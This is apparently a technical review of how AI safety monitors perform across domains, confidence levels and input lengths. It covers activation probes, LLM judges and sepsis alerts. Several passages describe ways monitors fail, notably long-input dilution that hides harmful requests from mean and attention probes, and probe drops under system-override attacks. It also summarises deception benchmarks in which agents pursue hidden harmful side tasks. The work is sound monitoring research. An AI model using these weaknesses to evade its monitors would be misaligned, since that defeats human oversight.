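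A rise in average accuracy can hide a decline in some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) tested image and text classifiers on five datasets in which a misleading cue usually goes with the right label. For example, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube in the X-ray and miss patients without one. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. On CelebA, a set of photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, accuracy in the worst group rose from 65% to 75% at half coverage, while accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

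Their explanation uses the margin, which is the confidence of a correct answer, or minus the confidence of a wrong one. With a threshold τ, the system abstains on every case whose margin lies between −τ and τ. Here is a small invented example with a threshold of 2:

| Group | Margins | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy when confidence is at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, −1, −2 | 8 of 10 (80%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
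| B | 2, 1, −1, −3, −4 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Both | | 10 of 15 (67%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |

Abstaining when the margin is near zero removes one correct and one wrong answer from each group. Group A, whose margins are mostly positive, goes from eight correct and two wrong to seven correct and one wrong. Group B, whose margins are mostly negative, goes from two correct and three wrong to one correct and two wrong, and its confident errors remain.

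For margins that follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the odds that an answer with confidence τ is right are

e^(2μτ/σ²).

The model's odds of being right rise with confidence if μ is positive and fall if μ is negative. With μ = −0.5 and σ = 1, the model is right 31% of the time overall, 27% of the time at a confidence of 1, and 12% at a confidence of 2. Jones and colleagues prove a more general result. For a broad class of symmetric distributions, raising the confidence threshold always improves a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts at 50% or more, and always lowers it otherwise.

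Chauhan's unanswerable questions fit this pattern. GPT-4o was wrong on about 90% of them, and its P(True) score was inverted. But the theorem doesn't cover every case. In two of the five datasets, the worst group's accuracy started above 50%, rose, and then fell, because its margins had a long tail of confident errors.

Jones and colleagues tried to fix this problem with group DRO, a training method that minimises the error of the worst group instead of the average error. It made the groups' margins more alike, and abstaining then helped every group, but the method needs group labels during training. Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) later showed in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* that abstaining can also harm a minority group when a model predicts a number instead of a category. They proved that every group improves as coverage falls if the model's predicted mean and variance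 are calibrated within each group, and proposed two training methods that aim for such conditions.

A more recent method, described in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), uses labelled examples to keep each group's error rate directly within a set limit, which was 10% in the experiments. The model then answers less often for groups on which it makes more errors, so the researchers advise operators to track how often each group receives an answer as well as how often the answers are wrong.

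## Monitors in domains they were not tuned on

Developers set a monitor's threshold, and often train the monitor itself, on one collection of data and then run it on another. Four things can differ between the two:

- **The base rate.** Bad cases become rarer or more common. TPR, FPR and AUROC can all stay the same while the share of alarms that are correct changes.
- **The benign inputs.** The harmless cases look different. If they score higher than the old ones did, FPR rises at the same threshold.
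- **The relation between signal and outcome.** The same score now goes with a different risk, so the ranking can weaken or even reverse, as entropy does across agent tasks.
- **The labels.** The new evaluation counts something else as a bad case, so measured performance changes even if the monitor and its inputs don't.

Real changes of domain usually combine several of these, and a drop in AUROC doesn't reveal which ones are responsible.

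### A changed base rate

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad. If a share π of all cases is bad, then

precision = π·TPR / [π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR].

McKenzie and colleagues tested their activation probes on test sets with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. The table applies their best probe's true positive rate of 43% and false positive rate of 1% to sets of 10,000 conversations with different proportions of high-stakes ones.

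| Share that is high-stakes | High-stakes flagged | Low-stakes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,150 | 50 | 98% |
| 5% | 215 | 95 | 69% |
| 1% | 43 | 99 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 100 | 4% |

The monitor separates the two kinds of conversation equally well in every row, but nearly all of its alarms in the first row are correct, compared with about one in 24 in the last.

A new base rate also spoils calibration. If nothing else has changed, an operator who knows the new rate can correct each score by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. For example, a score of 0.7 calibrated on balanced data has odds of 7 to 3. If the new base rate is 1%, the multiplier is 1/99, and the corrected probability is about 2.3%.

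### Confidence on distorted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) used image, text and advertising data to test how changing the inputs without changing the right answers affects a classifier's confidence. In the largest image tests, they trained classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each.

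One of the methods they compared was temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration. It divides the network's raw outputs by a constant, which the developer chooses on held-out data so that confidence matches accuracy. Calibration was good on undistorted images but got much worse as the distortion increased. The constant corrects only for the network's overconfidence on the original data, and distortion adds more. For example, if scaling brings a network's average confidence down to its accuracy of 85%, and blur then cuts accuracy to 50% but confidence only to 70%, the network is again overconfident, by 20 points.

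An ensemble that averaged the predictions of ten networks, each trained from a different random starting point, had the best accuracy and calibration on strongly distorted images. Five networks were enough for most of the gain. Making a single network larger didn't help, so the benefit came from combining networks and not from extra capacity.

Results on ordinary test data were a poor guide to which method would do best on altered or unfamiliar images. On handwritten digits, stochastic variational inference had the lowest accuracy on normal images but the best probability estimates when the digits were heavily rotated or moved. Temperature scaling did worse than nearly every other method on those altered digits. But when classifiers trained on one set of photographs were given images from an unrelated collection, temperature scaling produced the most uncertain predictions, which is correct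 for images that belong to none of the known categories.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have seen all four kinds of change in a monitor for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. In 2018, the medical-records company Epic Systems released the monitor, a model that scores each patient's risk, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the model, testing it on patients outside the developer's own data. Its AUROC was only 0.63. It detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to a summary in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs ranging from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations.

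Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The second version did better at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed earlier problems with its design, so the comparison doesn't show how much local tuning contributed.

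The researchers suggest several reasons for the first version's failures. One is that it used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards may add little. Another is that its outcome labels didn't match clinical definitions of sepsis.

Even the locally tuned version performed differently across health systems. The table shows its performance when each site's threshold is set to detect 60% of sepsis cases.

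| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold (0–100) | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would detect fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth has the highest AUROC and the lowest false positive rate, but a smaller share of its alerts is correct than at Oregon because sepsis is much rarer among its patients. If MetroHealth had Oregon's sepsis rate and kept its own error rates, about 51% of its alerts would be correct.

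The patients without sepsis also differ between hospitals. At Emory and MetroHealth, where AUROC is highest, the median visit lasted 0.2 days, compared with 0.9 days at Michigan and 1.25 days at Oregon. Many patients at Emory and MetroHealth evidently went home within hours, and they are probably easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this explanation in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They tested the second version on 198,494 visits to the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of the sepsis cases. About 70% of the patients without sepsis had visited the emergency department without being admitted. Just over half of the patient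 pairs used to calculate the overall AUROC therefore compare a sepsis patient admitted from the emergency department with someone who was not admitted. A doctor choosing which admitted patients to examine needs the model to distinguish among admitted patients, which is harder.

Dutta and colleagues also measured the effect of the labels by scoring the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis:

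| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | public-health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3, but its AUROC was higher for SEP-1. If one hospital reported 0.94 and another 0.85, the difference could be due entirely to how they defined sepsis.

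### High-stakes probes on real conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on conversations that they had GPT-4o write. On held-out conversations from the same source, AUROC was above 0.99. On six other datasets, most of them written by people, it averaged about 0.916. After examining the errors, the researchers identified three causes:

- **Noise.** In a collection of social-media posts about mental health, the probes raised false alarms on short remarks without context, such as "What's the schedule?". They also did so on longer posts that mixed alarming phrases with polite or hopeful ones.
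- **Missing context.** Looking up a stock price is normally routine, but it is high-stakes when an agent supplies live trading data for a financial company. The probes missed many such cases in a dataset of conversations with tool-using agents.
- **Unfamiliar kinds of harm.** Some datasets include hate speech, psychological harm and culturally specific references, which are subtler than the training examples.

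The first cause is a change in the benign inputs. The second is closer to a change in the relation between signal and outcome, because the same words have different stakes in different deployments. The researchers didn't test these explanations by experiment, and they say in another appendix that they don't know why the probes did worse than nearly all the language-model monitors on the mental-health posts.

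The labels may explain part of the gap, because a monitor can't consistently match labels that people disagree about. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and the researchers checked 20 examples from each dataset by hand. On Aya Redteaming, a multilingual set of prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, two human annotators agreed with each other only 58% of the time and with GPT-4o 75% of the time.

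The probes still generalized fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.90 on Aya Redteaming and 0.95 on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a set of real conversations that includes harmful requests. HH-RLHF's word frequencies diverged more from the training data than Aya's did (1.77 compared with 0.82), so the distance in vocabulary didn't predict which dataset would be harder. The probes did far better than a classifier that used only word statistics, but individual words could still cause errors. One probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency".

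Adding just 32 labelled examples from the new domain raised AUROC, and with more examples the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. All these results probably overstate the monitors' performance somewhat, because the test sets excluded conversations with ambiguous stakes, which occur in real traffic.

### Tool errors under attack

An attacker can change a monitor's domain on purpose. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained activation probes on ordinary agent runs and tested them on runs under attack. The agents worked on office, banking, travel and messaging tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. Just before each tool call, the probe used the model's last-layer activations to predict whether the call would be wrong, meaning it didn't match the benchmark's reference call.

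The three attack conditions were tool poisoning, system override and prompt injection, which hides malicious instructions in data the agent reads. Bhandari and Lingthep kept all runs of a task together when splitting the data, so no probe was tested on a task it had been trained on. The table compares the probe's AUROC with that of a simpler signal, the average entropy of the tokens in the tool call.

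| Model | Signal | Benign | Prompt injection | Tool poisoning | System override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Probe | 0.699 | 0.676 | 0.711 | 0.621 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Entropy | 0.718 | 0.723 | 0.733 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Probe | 0.621 | 0.642 | 0.642 | 0.575 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Entropy | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.799 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Probe | 0.695 | 0.702 | 0.731 | 0.431 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Entropy | 0.736 | 0.763 | 0.759 | 0.758 |

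Prompt injection and tool poisoning did little or no harm to the probes. System override lowered the AUROC of all three, with the largest drop, from 0.695 to 0.431, on Qwen2.5-14B. Entropy stayed within 0.03 of its benign value for every model and attack, so it transfers well, at least within this benchmark.

The probe's failure on Qwen2.5-14B is well established. Its AUROC was 0.327 below that of entropy, a difference that remained significant after correction for the study's 36 AUROC comparisons. The only other significant differences were for the same model and condition. It is less certain that the probe's signal reversed. With 309 tool calls, a chance-level AUROC has a standard error of at least 0.033, so the probe's AUROC of 0.431 is about two standard errors below 0.5. Steps from the same task also aren't independent. Bhandari and Lingthep don't know what caused the drop.

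The probes were also weak. Entropy outperformed them even on benign runs, where they had been trained, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a strong probe would perform under attack. The comparison also leaves out 311 errors in which the agent should have called a tool but didn't, because those steps had no tool-call tokens from which to compute entropy.

### Confidence on deception transcripts

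Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.80 on 191 mixed questions but about 0.50 on 306 transcripts that it had to check for suspicious behaviour. Confidence therefore seems to become uninformative in the domain where safety monitors need it, though the way the researchers assembled both sets makes the contrast harder to interpret.

The 191 questions are those the model was least confident about in each of eight datasets, and about 30 are deception transcripts. Difficulty varied greatly between the datasets. In the test portion, the model correctly answered none of the 11 questions from Humanity's Last Exam but six of the seven from a deception dataset called Hidden Agenda. The AUROC of 0.80 may therefore come partly from distinguishing hard datasets from easy ones.

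The 306 transcripts come from three deception datasets. In SHADE-Arena, an agent tries to carry out a harmful side task while doing legitimate work. In Web of Lies, an assistant defends false answers, and in Hidden Agenda, an assistant tries to steer a user towards an unsafe action, such as clicking a suspicious link. The researchers attribute the low AUROC mainly to SHADE-Arena, because the model was highly confident on that dataset but right only 59% of the time.

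Their accuracy figures imply that the model was right on about 86% of the other transcripts. About 44% of all pairs of a wrong and a right answer then match an error on SHADE-Arena with a correct answer on one of the other two datasets. Suppose confidence ranked 40% of those pairs correctly, and 60% of the pairs that match an error on the other two datasets with a correct answer on SHADE-Arena. The pooled AUROC would be 0.50 even if confidence ranked 57% of the remaining pairs correctly. Confidence could therefore carry a weak signal within the datasets, but the researchers didn't publish a separate AUROC for each one.

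The labels are another problem, because some of the model's confident errors may be defensible answers to the question it was asked. In SHADE-Arena, a transcript counts as deceptive only if the agent completed the harmful side task. An agent that tried and failed can therefore be labelled innocent, and a model that confidently calls its behaviour suspicious is marked wrong. Labels in the other two datasets depend partly on whether a human participant was deceived.

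The finding comes from one model and three unusual datasets, so it isn't evidence that confidence fails on safety tasks in general. It is still a good reason to test confidence locally before relying on it to route deception cases.

### Choosing a signal for a new task

*Does Confidence-Gating Work?*, a smaller study outside safety, found a similar difference between domains. It examined 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash to test whether low stated confidence identifies those that need human review. Stated confidence was useful on structured question-answering tasks but had little value on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The author trusts this difference more than the exact figures. A comparison with self-consistency covered only 110 decisions, and the author calls it exploratory.

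Testing many signals on one task and keeping the best one doesn't solve the problem. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) ranks 46 uncertainty scores by how well they detect hallucinations. It produces one ranking for each pairing of three models with four datasets, 12 in all. It compares rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of scores that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

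For the same model on different datasets, τ averaged only 0.09 to 0.13, so a score that beats another on one dataset has only about a 55% chance of beating it on a second. For different models on the same dataset, average τ ranged from 0.30 to 0.71, which means that about 65% to 86% of pairs of scores kept the same order. A test that matches only the task is therefore a better guide than one that matches only the model.

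Part of the difference between datasets comes from how errors are labeled. In RAGTruth, a statement is a hallucination if the supplied documents don't support it, even if it is true. In another dataset, the questions are about things that don't exist, and any response that fails to reject the question is an error. In a third, the errors are wrong short answers. Because the subject matter and the definition of an error changed together, their effects on the rankings can't be separated.

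Changing the model could also greatly affect how well a signal worked. On RAGTruth, the probability of the whole answer was one of the best signals for Mistral-7B, and it remained informative among answers of similar length, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.75. For the two Llama 2 models, it was near or below chance in the same comparison.

Two scores, claim-conditioned probability and CocoaMSP, had a high average AUROC and a fairly stable rank, but neither was reliable everywhere. Claim-conditioned probability checks whether the model's alternative tokens would have changed the meaning of its claim. CocoaMSP combines the probability of an answer with the differences in meaning between sampled answers.

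The bottom of the rankings was more stable than the top. Two scores based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a model's activations are compared with a reference set, were among the worst five in 10 of the 12 rankings. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that these scores do poorly because the same model produces both hallucinated and correct answers, so the activations for a hallucinated answer need not be unusual. The three models are small and old by current standards, so the best and worst scores may be different for newer ones.

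## Long inputs and long tasks

A monitor tuned on short prompts can fail on long ones even when the subject and the kind of harm stay the same. An activation probe scores every token and then combines the scores into one, and a combining rule that works for 100 scores may not work for 900,000. Long tasks also create more chances for false alarms, because the same monitor may check an agent 20 times during a 20-step task.

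### Combining token scores

A probe computes a score sⱼ for each token j from the model's activations at that token. There are four common ways to turn the scores of n tokens into a score for the whole input:

| Probe | Score for the whole input |
|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n |
| Attention | Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ, with wⱼ = e^(q·yⱼ) |
| Maximum | max(s₁, …, sₙ) |
| Rolling window | the largest value of (sₜ + … + sₜ₊ₖ₋₁) / k over all starting points t |

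In the attention formula, yⱼ stands for the token's activations and q for a list of learned numbers, so training determines which tokens get the most weight. The rolling window is the plain version that McKenzie and colleagues describe. It averages k neighbouring scores at a time and keeps the highest average.

In this invented example, a probe flags any input that scores above 0. A harmful request has 40 tokens that score 4 each, and ordinary tokens score −1. The short attack adds 60 ordinary tokens to the request, and the long attack adds 899,960. The long benign input has 900,000 tokens, all ordinary except one stray word that scores 6. The attention probe gives the harmful tokens and the stray word 100 times the weight of an ordinary token, and the rolling window covers ten tokens.

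| Probe | Short attack | Long attack | Long benign input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 3.93 | −0.98 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Rolling window | 4 | 4 | −0.30 |

The mean probe catches the short attack but misses the long one, because averaging 40 high scores with 900,000 low ones barely raises the mean. Attention weights delay this dilution but don't prevent it. For the harmful tokens to keep half of the total weight in the long attack, each would need about 22,500 times the weight of an ordinary token. The attention probe still scores the long attack 0.02 higher than the benign input, but ordinary text varies, so a gap that small would probably disappear in practice.

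The maximum probe makes the opposite mistake. It catches both attacks but also flags the benign input, which it ranks as the most dangerous of the three. If one benign token in a million is a stray word of this kind, about one 100-token prompt in 10,000 contains such a word, while a 900,000-token input contains 0.9 on average.

The rolling window gets all three right because it averages the stray word with nine ordinary neighbours. But it also dilutes any harmful passage much shorter than the window, and a long input still has hundreds of thousands of windows, any of which may score high by chance.

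### Google's probes on very long inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports how well these designs recognised requests for help with cyberattacks. The Google DeepMind researchers trained most of the probes on about 3,200 prompts, none of them long. They chose each threshold using short validation prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

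They made long attacks by combining a harmful request with public code repositories, placing the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They built long benign inputs in a similar way from ordinary coding requests, so length alone doesn't distinguish them from attacks. The benign inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Some of their probes have several "heads", each with its own learned scores. The maximum probe adds up the highest score from each head. The moving-average probe is trained as a mean probe. After training, it keeps a running average in which each new token counts for half, and takes the highest value that average reaches. The last two tokens make up 75% of the average, so the probe behaves much like a maximum.

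| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short benign inputs flagged | Long benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Maximum | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Rolling window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
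| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a prompt | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The mean and attention probes missed most of the long attacks. The maximum probe with 20 heads missed none, but it flagged 82.14% of the long benign inputs. That figure describes one trained probe, because the researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data, which contained no long inputs. Results for probes that take a maximum varied widely between starting points, so the gap between 7.76% and 82.14% may have little to do with the number of heads.

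The researchers found that the attention probe flagged none of the long benign inputs but missed attacks. This contradicts their stated reason for introducing the maximum probe, which was that the attention probe raises too many alarms on long inputs.

Harder requests are unlikely to be the main cause of the rise in missed attacks on long inputs, although the short and long attack sets use different harmful requests. The rolling-window probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash both missed fewer of the long attacks than of the short ones, while flagging about 1% or less of the long benign inputs, so the requests in the long set were probably no harder.

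The long set may also contain only 231 attacks. An appendix lists 1,718 long attacks in the test data, but nearly all the percentages fit a set of 231. If that is the right size, the mean probe missed 229 attacks, the attention probe 203 and the rolling-window probe 7. The large differences hold either way, but the difference between miss rates of 3.03% and 1.34% would be about four attacks.

These error rates come from fixed thresholds, so we can't tell from them whether the scores merely shifted or the probes lost their ability to rank long inputs. The attention probe kept some of that ability, since it flagged about 28 attacks and none of the 812 benign inputs. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks, but the researchers don't report how many false alarms it would have caused. The 20-head maximum probe might improve with a higher threshold.

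### Better pooling or longer training data

Google's preferred probe combines the rolling window with attention by taking a weighted average within each window of ten tokens. The weights in a window add up to 1 whatever the rest of the input contains, so text elsewhere can't dilute a harmful passage. But the weighting reduces the protection against stray words. In the invented example, the stray word would dominate its window and give it a score of 5.4, instead of −0.30 under a plain average.

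The attention probe does about as well as the rolling-window probe on long inputs if its training data includes them. Including them multiplied the resources needed for training by 22, because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory and the training system has to keep moving them in and out. The attention probe trained this way had a weighted error of 2.38% across all the test sets, compared with 2.64% for the rolling-window probe.

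A third option was to have AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, search through about 2,500 probe designs. The best one missed 4.76% of the long attacks and flagged 1.72% of the long benign inputs. The researchers describe this probe as trained only on short inputs. That is correct, but the search used some long inputs to score the designs, so the result is weaker evidence that a design can handle long inputs without any long data.

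A comparison on short texts would not have revealed the problem. On public classification tasks with no change in length, the ordinary attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, against 0.979 for the rolling-window version. A developer who relied on those tasks would have picked the ordinary probe, which misses seven out of eight long attacks.

Language-model monitors can have the same weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed more than half of the long attacks, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06%.

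The long test covers only short harmful requests among unrelated code. Harm that builds up over a conversation is a different problem, because each window may look harmless on its own. On conversations that turned malicious over several turns, the rolling-window probe missed 26.25% of attacks. The moving-average probe missed 5.41%, but it flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about security.

### Benign text full of alarming words

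A long conversation between experts can contain hundreds of words that also occur in attacks. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in conversations about biological and chemical weapons. Its probes update the score as each token arrives. The baseline, a design from Anthropic, averages the latest 16 token scores, but its training gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring windows, so a few technical terms can decide the outcome. The paper reports that this happened even though earlier training sets contained many harmless examples from the same fields.

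They changed the training in two ways. The probe now averages its K highest windows,

z = (1/K) × (sum of the K highest window averages),

with K set to 8. They also added a penalty for uneven scores, which applies only to benign conversations. An isolated spike should then count for less than evidence spread over a longer passage. The windows overlap, however, and a single extreme token raises all 16 windows that contain it. Eight high windows can therefore still come from one word.

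He and colleagues report that the new probe's true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate was 35.55% higher than that of earlier streaming probes. The gains were smaller in the chemical tests that isolate the two changes. On a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates, the new probe beat the baseline by 1.7 to 2.8 points on three models, with standard deviations of up to 2.6 points. Long professional conversations dense with technical terms remained difficult because their high scores are sustained, so neither averaging nor penalising spikes removes them.

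### False alarms over a whole task

A maximum probe raises an alarm if any token scores above the threshold. A monitor that checks an agent at every step and interrupts the task at the first alarm works the same way, with steps in place of tokens.

Suppose each check on a safe task has a probability p of raising a false alarm, and the checks are independent. One check stays silent with probability 1 − p, and all n checks stay silent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

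1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Real checks are rarely independent, because successive steps share most of their context. Without any assumption about how the checks are related, the task's false alarm rate R still has limits:

p ≤ R ≤ min(1, np).

R can't be lower than p, because the task has an alarm whenever its first check raises one. It can't exceed np, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Gao applies these results to activation monitors for agents. With a 5% false alarm rate per check, they give:

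| Checks per task | Alarms always coincide | Checks are independent | Alarms never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 22.6% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 40.1% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64.2% | 100% |

An operator can't tell from a monitor's false alarm rate per check how many tasks it will interrupt. At a rate of 5%, 1,000 safe tasks with ten checks each produce about 500 false alarms, which could fall on 50 tasks at every check or on 500 tasks once each.

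Repeated checks also give a monitor more chances to catch an unsafe task, but this may not make up for the false alarms. Suppose a check flags 60% of harmful steps and 5% of harmless ones, and each task has ten steps, one of which is harmful if the task is unsafe. If the checks are independent, the monitor flags at least one step in 75% of unsafe tasks and 40% of safe ones. It is 12 times as likely to flag a harmful step as a harmless one, but less than twice as likely to flag an unsafe task as a safe one.

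### Declaring the alarm unit

The alarm unit is the unit, such as a message or a task, that an operator counts as one false alarm when the monitor wrongly flags it. A reviewer who reads single messages may care about the rate per message. If an alarm stops an agent, it disrupts the whole task, and two alarms in one task may cause no more disruption than one. "A 5% false positive rate" could therefore mean that a monitor interrupts one safe task in 20 if the rate is per task, or nearly two in three if the rate is per message and each task contains many messages.

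The choice of unit isn't always obvious. Gao counts ten attempts at the same case as one unit, to represent systems that retry a task, and notes that the result doesn't estimate the false alarm rate of a single run. It also doesn't describe a system that stops after its first alarm, since that system would never make the remaining attempts. Some of the ten attempts may be safe and others unsafe, so one case can produce both a false alarm and a correct detection. If the unit is wrong, testing more attempts only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

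An operator can keep the false alarm rate per task below 5% by allowing each of the task's n checks a rate of 5%/n. The upper limit above guarantees this however the checks are related. But the stricter threshold will miss more harmful steps, and it is often stricter than necessary. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the second point about monitors that check an image generator at each stage of producing a picture. Scores at neighbouring stages are closely related, so the real false alarm rate can be well below the limit.

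The alternative is to set the threshold using the highest score from each safe run. *E-valuator* (2025) does this for agents, including on tasks whose number of steps isn't known in advance. This method can also need much less data. For 18 checks and a 5% limit, *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* gives a minimum of 19 safe runs, compared with 359 for separate thresholds at each check.

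Taking the highest score across a task's steps also introduces a length bias, much as differences in answer length bias tests of uncertainty scores. If a monitor's scores are pure noise, the highest of n₁ scores exceeds the highest of n₂ with probability n₁/(n₁ + n₂). When every unsafe task has 20 steps and every safe one has five, this useless monitor has an AUROC of 20/25, or 0.80.

Real tasks differ in length enough for this to matter. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 agent runs on four sets of tasks. On GAIA, a set of difficult research questions, failed runs averaged 7.8 steps and successful ones 4.0. If every run had the average length, random scores would predict failure with an AUROC of 0.66. On BFCL, a set of tool-use tasks, successful runs were longer (11.5 steps against 9.6), and the AUROC would be 0.45. A monitor that measures nothing would therefore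 appear to predict failure on GAIA and, weakly, success on BFCL.

### Judges on long trajectories

An operator can also have a language model judge the whole trajectory, the record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results, instead of combining scores from separate checks. Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as judges. They compared each model's labels for every step (correct, neutral or wrong) with those of human experts. The best judge's step accuracy, the share of steps on which it agreed with the experts, averaged 81.6%. Its first-error accuracy, the share of trajectories in which it found the same first wrong step as the experts or agreed that there was none, averaged 65.8%.

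Every judge did worse on the longest quarter of trajectories in each set. Step accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.49 points and first-error accuracy by 10.79 to 21.67 points, though the drops were generally smaller for the larger commercial models.

Part of the fall in first-error accuracy on longer trajectories would occur even if the judge were just as good at assessing each step, although the paper describes the metric as unaffected by length. To find a first error at step 16, a judge must avoid a false alarm on the 15 steps before it. If it labels each step correctly 95% of the time, independently, it finds a first error at step 4 in 81% of cases and one at step 16 in only 44%.

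The longest trajectories may also contain a different mix of steps. In three of the four sets, failed runs were longer than successful ones, and a much larger share of their steps were wrong (62.6% against 12.4% on GAIA). The two judges whose errors the researchers broke down erred toward calling steps correct, which lowers accuracy more where wrong steps are common. Step accuracy does fall, but the fall doesn't show how much length alone lowers it.

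*StepShield* (2026) measures how often a detector flags a misbehaving agent early enough to intervene. The rate for its language-model judge fell from 0.71 on trajectories of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on those of 15 to 20. The rates for the other three detectors fell by between 40% and 50%, so the longer trajectories were probably harder for any detector.

More context didn't always help the judge. Its rate was 0.52 with only the current step, 0.59 with the five preceding steps added, and 0.55 with the whole history. *StepShield* attributes this to irrelevant early steps diluting the signal, as they do in a mean probe, although the differences are small.

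Judges that compare two trajectories have to read twice as much as judges that score one. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the better of two attempts at the same task. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. This is weak evidence of a reversal, because the longest single input in their data has 29,622 tokens, so only a few of the longest pairs can exceed 32,000.

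Wang and colleagues also found that, on safety tasks, judges often failed to penalise a harmful action when the agent had first completed several harmless requests. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) found that only some language-model monitors collapsed as agent sessions grew longer, and that the monitors' results on short sessions didn't predict which ones would.

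## Measuring a monitor separately in each regime

A monitor's score can mean different things depending on domain, confidence or length, and a pooled figure may show none of these differences. To find them, an evaluator divides the test cases into strata, one for each regime, and measures the monitor separately in each.

### A stratified evaluation in five steps

1. Name the decision that the alarm triggers and the errors that matter for it. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gave four language-model judges 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. GPT-5.5 often referred an action to a person instead. If a referral counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the actions; if it doesn't, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8%. The lower figure is right only where somebody reads the referrals.
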